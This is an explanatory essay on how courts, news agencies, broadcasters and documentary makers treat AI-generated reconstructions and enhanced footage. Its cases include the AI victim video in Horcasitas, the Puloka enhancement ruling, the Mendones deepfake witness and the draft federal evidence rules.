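If Wales had stood up and said, "I think my brother would have forgiven you," Lang would have heard a sister's opinion. He could have considered how well she knew her brother and whether grief or faith had influenced her. When Pelkey's likeness gave the same opinion in the first person, it was easy to forget that it was Wales's. The opening announcement told Lang how the pictures and voice had been produced. According to Kristen Reller, who represented Horcasitas on appeal, the video never disclosed who had written the words.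 Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family replied that it was clearly credited to Wales.

Lang's words are the best evidence for the court's view. He was an experienced judge who knew AI had made the video, and he still spoke of "his obvious forgiveness" as though Pelkey had forgiven Horcasitas. Wales thinks this is unfair to him, because he spoke for about half an hour and, by her account, mentioned the video once. But Bot Mutiny points out that the remarks quoted in the court's opinion refer to it several times. Lang may also have been thinking of other evidence. One of Pelkey's brothers had read out something Pelkey wrote himself, and the state argued that the video was consistent with it.

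A more precise disclaimer might have reduced the confusion, such as a caption throughout the video reading, "Stacey Wales wrote these words. Christopher Pelkey never said them." The court's reasoning implies that this would have failed too. And a disclaimer that worked perfectly would have removed most of the reason to play the video. Wales could lawfully read the same script aloud, so the AI added only the impression that her brother was speaking.

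Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, also reads the decision as being about attribution. On that reading, the decision doesn't forbid every AI-made picture at sentencing. An AI-drawn map of the junction where Pelkey died would not attribute words to anyone, though a court would still have to ask where its details came from.

### The case for the video

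Wales readily admits she wanted to sway the judge. Her family had about two hours to convey her brother's 37 years of life to a judge who had never met him, and she thinks victims' families should have every opportunity to do that. No jury saw the video, and she made it only after the guilty verdict. She also compares AI to photography, which she says took about 15 years and five landmark cases to gain acceptance in American courts.

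Her comparison with photography is limited because a witness can confirm that a photograph matches the street it shows, but nobody can confirm what Pelkey would have said to the man who killed him.

The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales and her brother were close, she sincerely believed he would have said the words in it, and those words fit his written statement. The first two reasons support letting Wales give her opinion, which nobody disputed. The third counts the written statement twice, because Lang had already heard it in Pelkey's own words. The video added no evidence where it agreed with the statement, and the statement didn't support the parts that went further, such as the line about being friends.

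Several legal scholars saw little problem with the video when it first became known. According to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, the law professor Gary Marchant thought its value outweighed the risk of prejudice in this case. *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing Through AI?*, a legal commentary reprinted by Libertarian Guide, argues that courts should generally allow such videos within limits. By the time of sentencing, a defendant's guilt is no longer in question, so a moving video can't lead to a wrongful conviction. Appeal courts have also approved montages of photographs and videos of victims, and in 2009 California's Supreme Court considered an eight-minute video in a death penalty case. But these examples all used recordings of the victims, and the Arizona court allowed recordings as well as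 the AI-made video.

Many people also trust judges to discount emotional material better than jurors would. Jules Epstein, a law professor at Temple University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Pennsylvania judges have discretion to let relatives bring materials such as photographs to a sentencing, and distinguished this from showing an AI video to a jury. The distinction is generally sensible, but Lang's response suggests it offers little protection.

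Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, came closest to anticipating the result. She declined to discuss the video, but in a 2025 press report copied in the AI Incident Database she said victims' statements can be emotional as long as they don't deprive anyone of a fundamentally fair trial. The appeals court used much the same standard 16 months after the hearing.

Lang is due to conduct the new sentencing, but it still had no firm date in October 2026. There appears to have been no new sentence or further appeal by early December. Wales told Gault that she was prepared to read the script herself and that "Chris's sentiment does not change."

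### AI enhancement and *State of Washington v. Puloka*

Wales's video was almost entirely synthetic. AI enhancement is harder to judge because it starts from a real recording.

Prosecutors accused Joshua Puloka of fatally shooting three people outside a bar near Seattle in September 2021. He said he acted in self-defence. A bystander's phone video of part of the incident was blurry, so the defence had a video producer sharpen it with Topaz Video AI, a program sold to the general public, and asked to show the result to the jury. Judge Leroy McCullough refused the request in *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024).

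A forensic video analyst working for the prosecution had found that the enhanced frames contained about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals, as happens when software makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high. Suppose a hand and whatever it is holding cover 5 by 5 pixels in the phone's recording. In the enhanced version they cover 20 by 20, or 400 pixels. The camera supplied at most 25 of these, and the software generated the other 375. The analyst also found that the software had removed some information and changed the shapes of objects.

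Adding many pixels doesn't by itself make an enhancement unreliable. Ordinary zooming also adds pixels, usually by averaging the ones next to them. Zooming has been disputed too. At Kyle Rittenhouse's 2021 murder trial in Wisconsin, the defence objected when prosecutors wanted to zoom in on a video with an iPad. Averaging follows a fixed formula that another analyst can repeat, and it leaves a blurry object blurry. An AI model fills the gap with patterns it learned from other footage, which Criminal Legal News calls statistical prediction, not sharpening. If the model's training footage often showed hands holding phones, it may turn a grey smudge in a hand into a phone with clean edges, even if the object was a gun.

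Washington's courts accept a new scientific method only if specialists in the field generally accept it. McCullough found that forensic video analysts had not accepted AI enhancement. The producer had no forensic training and could not say what footage the model was trained on. McCullough also feared that the enhanced video would confuse the jury, muddle eyewitness testimony and lead to a "trial within a trial" about the software. The defence could still use the original video.

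Criminal Legal News, which is written mainly for people defending criminal cases, warns that defence lawyers can't examine a model's training data or reproduce its results. In Puloka's case the prosecution made those objections to an enhancement the defence wanted, but they apply equally whichever side offers the evidence. Police increasingly use AI to clarify footage and match people in it to suspects, "sometimes in error", according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025).

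An enhanced recording is easier to check than a picture made from a description because the original usually survives. An opponent can compare the two frames and see where the software added an edge or a finger. The driver in the hit-and-run example has no original frame to compare with her picture. If she had a blurry photograph of the dent, she would do better to give the insurer that photograph, with any enhanced copy clearly marked.

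### The fake witness in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

In both of these cases, the court knew that AI was involved. But in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, plaintiffs without a lawyer presented a video as a real witness's testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was flat and disjointed, and that the face was blurry and repeated the same expressions every few seconds. She concluded that the video was a deepfake. The witness was apparently a real person who also appeared in genuine evidence.

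On 9 September 2025 Kolakowski dismissed the case as a penalty, and she later refused to reconsider. The University of Colorado Boulder describes the case as one of the first known in which someone deliberately used a deepfake in court.

The dismissal did not depend on whether the plaintiffs' housing complaints were justified. The video was not the witness's testimony, even if she would have said the same things in person. The plaintiffs lost the chance to prove claims that might have been valid, and the tenant with the leaking ceiling would risk the same.

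Kolakowski caught this fake because it was badly made. A judge can't count on finding a repeating twitch in a video from a 2026 generator, and many parties in small cases can't afford a forensic expert.

### Acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence

Lawyers call AI evidence acknowledged if the party offering it says that AI produced it, and unacknowledged if the party presents it as something else. For acknowledged evidence, courts mainly ask whether it is reliable. The enhanced video in *Puloka* was acknowledged, so McCullough examined how the software worked and what specialists thought of it. For unacknowledged evidence, the main issue is whether it is authentic, meaning that it is what the party claims. Once Kolakowski decided that no witness had recorded the video in *Mendones*, she did not need to consider how accurate the software was.

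*Horcasitas* shows that acknowledging the use of AI doesn't always settle the question of authenticity. The family acknowledged that the face and voice were synthetic, but the court could not accept the video's presentation of Wales's words as a true representation of Pelkey.

Courts don't yet handle AI-made depictions and enhanced recordings consistently. The Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder found that American courts lack clear, shared guidelines even for storing and presenting ordinary video. Its report recommends national standards for AI evidence and training to help judges and jurors assess it.

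### Draft Rules 707 and 901(c)

The committee that writes the federal rules of evidence has spent three years considering whether AI needs its own rules. It has looked at a separate draft rule for each kind of evidence.

Draft Rule 707 covers evidence that is acknowledged to be AI-generated. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains the problem in the May 2026 *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). An expert who relies on AI already has to satisfy Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony. But a party might avoid that rule by offering the AI's output without an expert, perhaps through someone who merely "pressed the button". Nobody can cross-examine the software, and its faults may be hard to find.

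The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. Some people replied that there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the draft's term, "machine-generated", was too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to refer to artificial intelligence instead.

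The revised version would apply to output that would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a human witness. The party offering the output would have to show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof. During the comment period, some people had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

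Puloka's lawyers would probably have failed under this draft too, because their witness could not explain the model. The draft would also make it harder to rely on a software company's written certificate, which *Admitting AI Art as Demonstrative Evidence* suggests as a substitute for a live witness. Furman lists such certificates among the ways AI output might reach a jury without passing the test for experts.

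Draft Rule 901(c) covers suspected deepfakes. At present, a party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, so a judge who thinks a video is probably fake may still have to let the jury see it. Mitchell explains in a *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* article that the draft would sometimes raise this standard. The objecting party would first need enough evidence to support a finding that the item is a deepfake. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

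The first step is meant to stop people from dismissing genuine recordings just by saying they could be fake. If the tenant submitted a real photograph of the ceiling, the landlord could not force a full inquiry just by mentioning AI. The landlord would need some evidence, such as a window in the wrong place or an AI watermark in the file. This protects honest people, but it could also protect a good fake if the opponent can't afford to have it examined.

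Mitchell urges the committee to adopt the proposal immediately, because amending the rules takes about three years. The committee has been more cautious, and neither draft rule, 901(c) or 707, is law. It had earlier kept 901(c) in reserve, partly because few disputes about deepfakes had reached the courts. On 7 May 2026, it decided not to recommend Rule 707 for now and put off both that draft and the problem of deepfakes for further study at its next meeting.

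### Which rule covers an open illustration

If the driver's dispute were in federal court and she wanted to show the jury a picture labelled as AI-made, neither draft would normally apply.

| Rule | Status | What it tests | Does it cover the driver's open illustration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 107 | In force since December 2024 | Whether an aid's dangers substantially outweigh its usefulness | Yes |
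| Draft Rule 707 | Under study in May 2026 | Whether AI output is reliable enough to be evidence | Only if she offers it to prove something that would need an expert |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | In reserve, with deepfakes under study in May 2026 | Whether a suspected deepfake is authentic | No, because she doesn't claim that it is a photograph |

Draft 901(c) wouldn't help the van's owner, because the driver openly presents the picture as an AI-made illustration. That makes the picture authentic, even if it shows the dent inaccurately.

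Draft 707 concerns output that a party offers as evidence, not illustrative aids. The driver's memory of the collision isn't expert testimony either. But if she argued that the picture proved how deep the dent was or how fast the van was going, she would be using the generator as an expert. She would then have to show that it can work out such things reliably. An ordinary image generator can't do that from a written description. The draft also defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". That fits facial recognition better than a program that draws pictures, so the parties might argue about whether the rule applied.

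The remaining rule is Rule 107, which was not written with AI in mind. It doesn't specifically require anyone to identify which details the software invented, so the judge or the other side has to ask.

Even in federal court, a case like *Horcasitas* would probably fall outside all three rules, because the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing. The Arizona court relied instead on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which protects defendants from a fundamentally unfair sentence but doesn't give judges specific criteria for assessing similar videos.

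### What "made with AI" leaves out

Writing "made with AI" under the driver's picture isn't full disclosure, though she might think it is. The judge at her small-claims hearing would learn from the label that no camera recorded the scene, but not that she clearly remembers a white van and a dent in the rear door and has no idea how deep the dent was. The judge could then believe the invented depth, or ignore the colour and the door, which she does remember.

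The Pelkey video mixed its sources in the same way. The embedded clips were real, and the face was based on a real photograph. The message of forgiveness reflected what Wales believed about her brother, with some support from his written statement, and the line about being friends was her own. The opening announcement didn't distinguish these sources. In *Serge*, lawyers could make those distinctions by questioning the animator and the experts.

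The driver could tell the judge where her details came from in two sentences: "I remember the van's colour, the direction it came from and which door it hit. The software chose everything else, including the depth of the dent." If she included something the van driver had shouted, she would also need to say who heard it and whether the words were exact. Identifying the sources would be easy for a plan of the street, because she would have put in most of the details herself. For a realistic video of the collision, a complete list of what the software invented would be too long for anyone to read.

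## Reconstruction rules in news, documentary and human rights work

Unlike a judge, who can ask the driver where the depth of the dent in her picture came from, people watching the evening news can't ask about the pictures they see, and most look at each one for only a few seconds. Journalists therefore have to ask those questions before they publish, and many news organisations have written rules about what their staff may reconstruct. Documentary makers have looser guidance, and some human rights groups worked out their position only after a public mistake.

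### The Felix Bloch simulation

On 21 July 1989, ABC's *World News Tonight* reported that the American authorities suspected Felix Bloch, a senior diplomat, of spying for the Soviet Union. The report showed grainy footage, resembling surveillance film, of a man who looked like Bloch handing a briefcase to another man in the street. ABC had staged the scene, with its employees playing both men. The network had meant to label the footage "simulation" on screen, but the label was missing when the report first aired. The anchor, Peter Jennings, apologised on air a few days later.

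Bloch really was under investigation, but prosecutors never charged him. He denied spying and said he knew the other man as a fellow stamp collector. According to later published accounts, French agents had watched Bloch leave a bag under a table in a Paris hotel, and the other man had taken it. If those accounts are right, a bag did change hands, but ABC's film got the place, the luggage and the gesture wrong. The gesture matters most, because passing a briefcase to a contact in the street looks guilty in a way that leaving a bag under a table may not.

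People who retell the story usually blame the missing label. With it, viewers would have known that no camera recorded the scene, but not that ABC was guessing about how the handover happened.

### News agencies and press photographers

The agencies that sell pictures to other news organisations have the strictest rules. The Associated Press (2024), or AP, bans fabrication in words, photos, graphics, sound and video, and AP journalists don't "stage or re-enact events for the camera or microphone". They may pose someone for a portrait, but the caption or accompanying notes must explain the circumstances. They can't add sound effects to a recording or use sound from another event.

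AP lets its staff draw graphics, but a graphic may show only what they know, and they must not "project, surmise or estimate" in one. Under that rule, an AP artist could draw the driver's street, her parked car and the direction the van came from if reporters had confirmed them, but would have to leave out the depth of the dent. When AP combines photographs into a graphic, the result must not look like a photograph.

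AP's rules on AI follow from these. *Standards around generative AI* (Barrett, 2023) set them out. Staff may not use generative AI to add or remove anything in a photo, video or audio recording. They also may not send out AI-made images that they suspect are false depictions of reality. The one exception is an AI image that is the subject of a story, which needs a clear label in its caption. AP revised its guidelines in July 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) lists uses of AI that include translation, transcription and headlines, but not making images.

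Other agencies have similar rules. Agence France-Presse forbids staging or editing that gives a false picture of events, and Getty allows the removal of dust or red eye but not extreme changes of colour or light, according to University of South Wales' *How news organisations decide whether a photo is 'too edited'*. In March 2024 several agencies withdrew an edited portrait of the Princess of Wales and her children because the editing went further than their standards permit. Nobody doubted that the family had sat for the portrait, so the agencies were judging only the recording claim.

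The National Press Photographers Association, the main body for American photojournalists, has a shorter code. Members must not manipulate images or sound "in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects", as quoted in Revolutions in Communication's *Images & Ethics*. They should also resist staged photo opportunities, according to CUNY's *Photo Ethics*. Neither clause mentions reconstructions or sets wording for labels. The University of Georgia's visual journalism programme reads the code as broad enough to forbid generated imagery, but urges newsrooms to state the ban explicitly. This is sensible, because a photographer could argue that a labelled AI picture misleads nobody.

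Writing with Light is a group of photographers and organisations. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Statement of Principles*, the group rejects publishing a photorealistic AI image as if it were a photograph, and asks for any departure from its principles to be explained in a caption, credit or icon.

Newsrooms have never fully agreed about staging. The Online News Association's *Photos and video* explains that some let photographers pose or re-enact events, while others consider this bad policy and want any exception disclosed in the caption. Poynter (2025), an American journalism institute, likewise lets each newsroom decide whether to ban generated images altogether in its template for AI policies. The template does advise against manipulating real people and events, and it warns that visual AI carries the greatest risk to audience trust.

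### British broadcasters

Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting, judges reconstructions by whether they mislead the audience. Rule 2.2 of its code (Ofcom, 2019) says that factual programmes "must not materially mislead the audience". Rule 2.10 requires that simulated news, including in documentaries, leave "no reasonable possibility" of anyone taking it for actual news. ABC's film of Bloch would clearly have failed this test. Neither rule bans reconstructions or prescribes a label, so a programme can satisfy them with an obvious visual style, a caption or a line of narration. News itself must meet a separate rule on accuracy.

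Ofcom has decided it doesn't need a special rule for AI. In its 2023 *Note to Broadcasters Synthetic media including deepfakes*, Ofcom listed the existing rules on misleading material, accuracy, fairness and privacy and said it was confident they would protect audiences. It has since proposed similar rules for the BBC's online material in its *Consultation BBC Online Material Code*.

A case from before image generators shows how the main rule applies to a true event. In 2011 an ITV documentary, *Exposure: Gaddafi and the IRA*, included a clip labelled as IRA film from 1988, supposedly showing an attack on a British Army helicopter. The clip came from a video game. The IRA really had attacked a helicopter in 1988, and ITV said its editors had picked the wrong clip by mistake. Ofcom accepted that the harm was limited but did not consider that enough of an excuse. It found that ITV had misled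 viewers and called the errors a significant breach of audience trust.

A programme can also break the rule when all its pictures are genuine. In 2025 Ofcom investigated a BBC documentary about children in Gaza because it had not told viewers that the young narrator's father was a deputy minister in the Hamas government. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the production company knew this before the broadcast. Ofcom found the programme materially misleading. An AI label addresses only one of the ways a factual film can mislead people.

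The BBC adds its own guidelines to Ofcom's rules. It normally expects a reconstruction to be based on substantial, verifiable evidence and to be recognisable as a reconstruction, and its news programmes should not generally stage reconstructions of current events. Its guidance on AI is stricter for news than for other programmes. Staff must not use generative AI for factual research or news stories, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. In an interview with EBU (2025), the association of public broadcasters, the BBC said it would label any AI output "that could be mistaken for real". According to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, the latest edition of the guidelines took effect on 1 September 2025 and gives more attention to AI.

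### Documentary makers

Documentary makers have no regulator of their own in the United States. The closest they have to a common rule is guidance from the Archival Producers Alliance, whose members find and license old footage for films. The guidance began with an open letter in late 2023. The Archival Producers Alliance's *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines* describes film-makers who used AI to generate historical voices without telling the audience, or generated "historical" images when they could have looked for real ones. Stephanie Jenkins, one of the group's founders, had discovered that producers were already making false historical footage with little or no disclosure, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance*.

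The Archival Producers Alliance released its guidelines at a film festival in Maine in September 2024. They rest on four concerns: the value of primary sources, transparency, the law, and the ethics of simulating human beings. The group asks film-makers to take particular care over new material and over changes to a primary source that could mislead people about its meaning. It leaves them to judge what would be misleading in each film. The guidelines don't ban anything, and the group can't punish anyone who ignores them.

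The group's most practical proposal is for productions to keep a record of their AI use. It would list the software and prompts, much as documentary cue sheets already list every piece of music, according to Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024). A film-maker who later wants to reuse a shot could then find out that it was generated. The record would also help to show which details someone had chosen and on what basis, a question that came up in *Serge*.

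Voices are a good test of the guidance. In *Roadrunner*, a 2021 film about the chef Anthony Bourdain, the director Morgan Neville used a synthetic copy of Bourdain's voice to read a few lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded. The film did not tell viewers, and many felt cheated when Neville mentioned it in interviews. Actors have read dead people's letters in documentaries for decades with little objection. *Is There an Ethical Path for GenAI in Documentaries?*, an IndieWire article, explores this difference. Audiences know that an actor is reading, whereas a copy of the writer's own voice seems to come from a recording. The copy also adds a tone that the writer may never have intended.

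The director Haley Watson wanted Jaime, the subject of a film, to read from old diaries, but Jaime's voice had changed since then, following a transition and hormone treatment. Watson thought of using AI to recreate the earlier voice. Jaime was "very involved in how this comes together", Watson says in the Producers Guild of America's *Tool Kit Archival Producers Alliance* (2025). Unlike Bourdain, Jaime could object to a reading that sounded wrong. Viewers would still need to know how Watson made the voice.

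The table compares the rules on reconstruction. The alliance's row describes advice, and the others describe binding codes or conditions of membership.

| Organisation | What people may reconstruct | What they must disclose | What is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Graphics, from known facts only | Posed portraits, and AI images that are themselves news | Re-enactments, and AI additions to or removals from recordings |
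| National Press Photographers Association | Not specified | Not specified | Manipulation that misleads viewers or misrepresents subjects |
| Ofcom | Anything that does not materially mislead | No fixed label, but nobody should mistake simulated news for real news | Materially misleading factual programmes |
| BBC | Mainly past events, on good evidence | Reconstructions, and AI output that people could take for real | Generative AI for news stories |
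| Archival Producers Alliance | Left to the film-maker's judgement | AI material, to viewers and in production records | Nothing outright, but it warns against misleading changes |

### Why agencies are stricter

An agency loses control of a picture once it sends it out. AP estimates that more than half the world's population sees its material each day, mostly through other companies' websites, newspapers and broadcasts. A subscriber's editor may crop the picture, rewrite the caption and put it beside a different story, so an agency that relied on labels would depend on thousands of outside editors to keep them. A documentary maker, however, decides what comes before and after each shot, and can use a narrator or a recurring visual style to teach viewers which scenes are staged.

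The customers also want strict rules. When AP, a cooperative owned by its member news organisations, began working with language models, members and customers demanded feeds containing "nothing that AI has touched". AP's managers responded with a few red lines, including no generated imagery, according to News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*. A newspaper pays an agency partly so that it doesn't have to check each picture, and it would have to check all of them if even one in a thousand were an illustration.

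News agencies often publish pictures while people are still arguing about what happened, and sometimes before the police or a court have established anything. A reconstruction made then would have to fill the gaps with guesses, and readers might act on them. Documentaries usually appear years later, when there may be trial records, memoirs and several competing accounts. They also tend to deal with events that archive material doesn't fully cover.

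AP's position is much older than AI image generators. When AP moved to digital editing in 1990, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, told staff in a memo reprinted by Nieman Reports that AP "does not alter photographs" and that the answers to new questions about editing "all come from old values".

Documentary makers also supply one another, routinely reusing footage from earlier films, which narrows the difference between the two trades. The alliance's open letter warned that generated material shown as real in one film would pass into others and risk "forever muddying the historical record". In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, the founders say documentary depends on viewers believing that what a film presents as true is true. Even if a film's viewers can tell that a scene is generated, someone can post ten seconds of it online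 without the narration, and the agencies' reason for strictness then applies to the clip.

### Errol Morris and re-enactment

Film-makers argued about staged scenes long before AI. Nieman Lab compares that dispute with the present one, but doesn't accept that re-enactment and AI generation are the same. The best case for re-enactment comes from Errol Morris, whose film *The Thin Blue Line* (1988) helped free an innocent man.

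In November 1976 someone shot and killed Robert Wood, a Dallas police officer, during a traffic stop. A jury convicted Randall Dale Adams, largely on the word of David Harris, a teenager who had been with Adams earlier that day, and of people who claimed to have driven past. Morris interviewed them and staged the shooting repeatedly, changing it to fit each account. In one version Wood's partner is standing behind the police car, where she said she was. In another she is sitting inside it with a milkshake, which flies through the air in slow motion when the shots begin. Her position affects how much of the driver she could have seen.

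Morris has said that he never staged what he believed had happened. The scenes showed witnesses' claims, several of them false, and the film presented each claim alongside the person who made it. A viewer who sees two incompatible versions can't treat both as a record, and has a reason to ask which witness is wrong. In a 2008 essay for *The New York Times*, Morris argued that no style of filming guarantees truth, whether it uses actors or a hand-held camera. According to Morris, the re-enactments directed attention to particular details so that people could reason about them.

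The re-enactments helped viewers see the inconsistencies in the old testimony, but other evidence undermined the conviction. Witnesses had changed or contradicted their stories, prosecutors had withheld material, and Harris came close to confessing in a taped conversation at the end of the film. A Texas court set the conviction aside in 1989.

This defence covers much less than people sometimes want it to. ABC staged only the incriminating version of Bloch's handover, so viewers had nothing to compare it with. Most requests to an image generator are similar, because the user wants a picture of the account they believe. A user could follow Morris more closely by asking for two versions of a collision, one for each driver's account, and naming the source of each. But Morris decided where to put the milkshake, while a generator might arbitrarily move the police car or change the street lighting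 between versions. A viewer could mistake those changes for part of the dispute.

### Amnesty's pictures of Colombian protesters

In 2021 Colombian police responded violently to a national strike, and Amnesty International and others documented killings, beatings and sexual violence. To mark the anniversary in 2023, Amnesty's Norwegian branch posted several AI-made pictures on social media. The best known showed police officers dragging away a young woman wrapped in a Colombian flag. It carried a small-print notice in the corner that AI had made it.

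Viewers soon noticed that the flag's colours were in the wrong order, the uniforms were out of date and the faces were oddly smooth. Photojournalists objected more strongly to Amnesty using an invented picture at all than to these mistakes. Many had taken risks to photograph the real protests, and there were plenty of pictures to choose from. One of them, Juancho Torres, asked what credibility an organisation has once it publishes AI-generated images.

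Amnesty said it had wanted to protect protesters. Those who had shown their faces in 2021 still risked prosecution or reprisals, so a photograph of a real arrest might have harmed the person in it. Amnesty removed the pictures anyway, and its Americas director, Erika Guevara Rosas, said it did not want the criticism to distract from the victims and their demands for justice.

The worry about reprisals was reasonable, but Amnesty could have cropped or darkened a real photograph, shown a protester from behind, or commissioned a drawing. AP's methods for hiding a source include filming the person in silhouette or showing only a shadow on a wall. Any of these would have kept a link to an actual protest. The AI picture didn't depict any particular woman's arrest, so it had no real subject who needed protection or could say whether it was accurate.

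The mistakes did more damage than they would have in an advertisement, because Amnesty relies on a reputation for careful evidence when it asks governments to accept findings about abuses they deny. An official who wanted to reject its report on Colombia could now point to a flag with its stripes in the wrong order.

### *Exhibit A-i*

That same year the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn published *Exhibit A-i*, a set of AI-made pictures of life in Australia's offshore immigration detention centres. Governments had kept journalists and cameras almost entirely out of the centres on Nauru and on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. The firm drew on the statements of 32 people who had been held there or in related facilities. Photojournalists helped turn the statements into pictures and worked with the former detainees to correct them.

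The makers created the pictures because the public had heard a great deal about the centres but seen very little of them. Guards and contractors had written thousands of incident reports, which *The Guardian* published in 2016 as the Nauru files, but a written report of an assault doesn't hold attention the way a picture does. The project disclosed that the pictures were AI-made and presented the testimony beside them, so readers could check each picture against the account of someone who had been there.

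This process is much better than Amnesty's, but the pictures look like documentary photographs. A former detainee can confirm that a tent was crowded and that the guard stood by the door, but may not remember the guard's expression, which the generator had to supply anyway. Someone who comes across the picture on social media, without the statement, sees a convincing photograph of an abusive guard. The word "exhibit" in the title adds to this impression, because lawyers present exhibits in court as evidence.

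Some real pictures did exist. Behrouz Boochani, a Kurdish journalist detained on Manus, secretly filmed there on a phone and made a documentary with the footage, *Chauka, Please Tell Us the Time* (2017). His shots are often dull, showing fences, corridors and men waiting. They record the uneventful days that testimony about the worst moments tends to leave out. The AI pictures can accompany such footage to illustrate what people say happened off camera. If they circulated more widely than the footage, viewers might come to picture the centres mainly from the generated images.

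### Holocaust pictures

In mid-2025 the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial warned about Facebook pages that were posting AI-made portraits of supposed victims, some with text copied from the memorial's own posts. The BBC then traced many such pictures to a network of content creators in Pakistan, whom Facebook was paying for popular posts. Their pictures included a prisoner playing a violin and lovers meeting at a fence. In January 2026 German memorial sites published an open letter asking social media companies to act against such material.

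The makers wanted money, which makes them easy to condemn, but their pictures would still be objectionable if a sincere teacher had made them. The memorial regards an invented face as disrespectful to the dead, partly because the camps had already stripped people of their names and identities. About 39,000 registration photographs of Auschwitz prisoners survive. When a post attaches a generated face to a real victim's name, the face may replace a photograph that exists or hide the fact that none does. Most of the roughly 1.1 million people killed there have no photograph, and that absence is part of the history.

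The risk is even greater when people deny that the event happened, as Holocaust deniers do. In 1944, prisoners forced to work at the gas chambers secretly took four photographs near one of them, and the Polish resistance smuggled the film out. Historians know where the photographer stood and can compare the pictures with plans and testimony. An invented picture of the same place can't pass these checks, and it adds to the liar's dividend by giving deniers something they can truthfully call fake.

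Memorials and historians accept some pictures that are not photographs. The French painter David Olère had been one of those forced labourers, and after the war he drew the crematoria from memory. In the 2000 trial of David Irving's libel suit against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, the architectural historian Robert Jan van Pelt used Olère's drawings as part of the evidence for the gas chambers. The drawings matched building plans that Olère could hardly have seen. Nobody could mistake them for photographs, and they were credible because Olère had been there.

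Altered photographs can be acceptable as well. The Brazilian artist Marina Amaral coloured some of the registration portraits by hand in a project with the memorial, which kept the originals available beside the new versions. The USC Shoah Foundation, an archive of survivors' testimony in Los Angeles, filmed survivors each answering hundreds of questions. When a museum visitor asks a question, software plays the recorded answer that fits best. The survivor seems to be holding a conversation, but every word is one they chose to say, a safeguard the Pelkey video lacked.

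### Altered pictures from Minneapolis

In January 2026, federal immigration officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis, Renée Good on the 7th and Alex Pretti on the 24th. Bystanders filmed both shootings, so the public had real footage within hours, but people still altered it.

The officer who shot Good was wearing a mask. Social media users, with the respectable aim of holding an official to account, asked AI tools, including the chatbot Grok, to remove it. They shared the resulting face as though it were the officer's, but the tools could only invent what was under the mask. Some users attached the name Steve Grove, and at least two men with that name, one of them the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, faced accusations about a shooting they had nothing to do with. Reporters identified the actual officer from court records within days.

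After Pretti's death, AI-enhanced frames from the videos also spread. In one widely shared image, an agent had no head. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it in the US Senate while condemning the shooting, and his office later expressed regret, saying staff had not realised it was altered. Whoever made the picture may only have wanted a clearer view. Durbin could have made his argument with the unaltered videos, which were available and showed more.

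Between the two shootings, officers arrested the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong over a protest at a church in nearby St Paul. The homeland security secretary posted a picture of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The White House then posted a version altered to show her in tears. A White House official responded to criticism by saying that "the memes will continue". Calling the picture a meme explains very little, since it came from a government account and looked like a news photograph of an actual arrest.

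AP's rules prohibit all of these because someone used AI to change a recording, though a test based on whether the event happened would allow them all.

### What separates accepted from condemned pictures

Disclosure is the first requirement, but it can't fully explain which AI reconstructions are acceptable. Amnesty disclosed its use of AI and still had to withdraw its pictures, while *Exhibit A-i*, which used the same kind of disclosure and an equally realistic style, is much easier to defend.

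The existence of real pictures explains more of the criticism. It was the photographers' main complaint about Colombia and one of the alliance's first complaints about documentaries, and it makes the Minneapolis alterations look pointless as well as misleading. It can even count against a picture that deceives nobody. In 2025 the *Manila Bulletin*, a Philippine newspaper, ran a comic-style AI drawing of athletes with a story about a regional sports event. DW's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet* includes it among the year's criticised examples because real images were available. A visible style removes the risk that people will mistake a drawing for a photograph, but readers can still ask why the newspaper didn't show what the athletes actually looked like. That complaint is much less serious than deception, and an editor can fairly disagree with it.

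A picture based on testimony can be checked against what the witness described. Olère and the former detainees behind *Exhibit A-i* could say what a scene was supposed to show, and a critic could test their accounts. Amnesty had collected plenty of testimony about Colombia but did not tie its picture to any of it. Sourcing isn't enough by itself. ABC had sources for its report on Bloch, but they hadn't described the scene it filmed.

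Consent and review protect the person depicted more than the viewer. Jaime could make sure the recreated voice was fair to Jaime, and a former detainee could reject a picture that trivialized what had happened. Neither could speak for other people in the picture, such as a guard for whom the software generated a fictional face. The Pelkey video misled a judge even though a loving sister had approved it.

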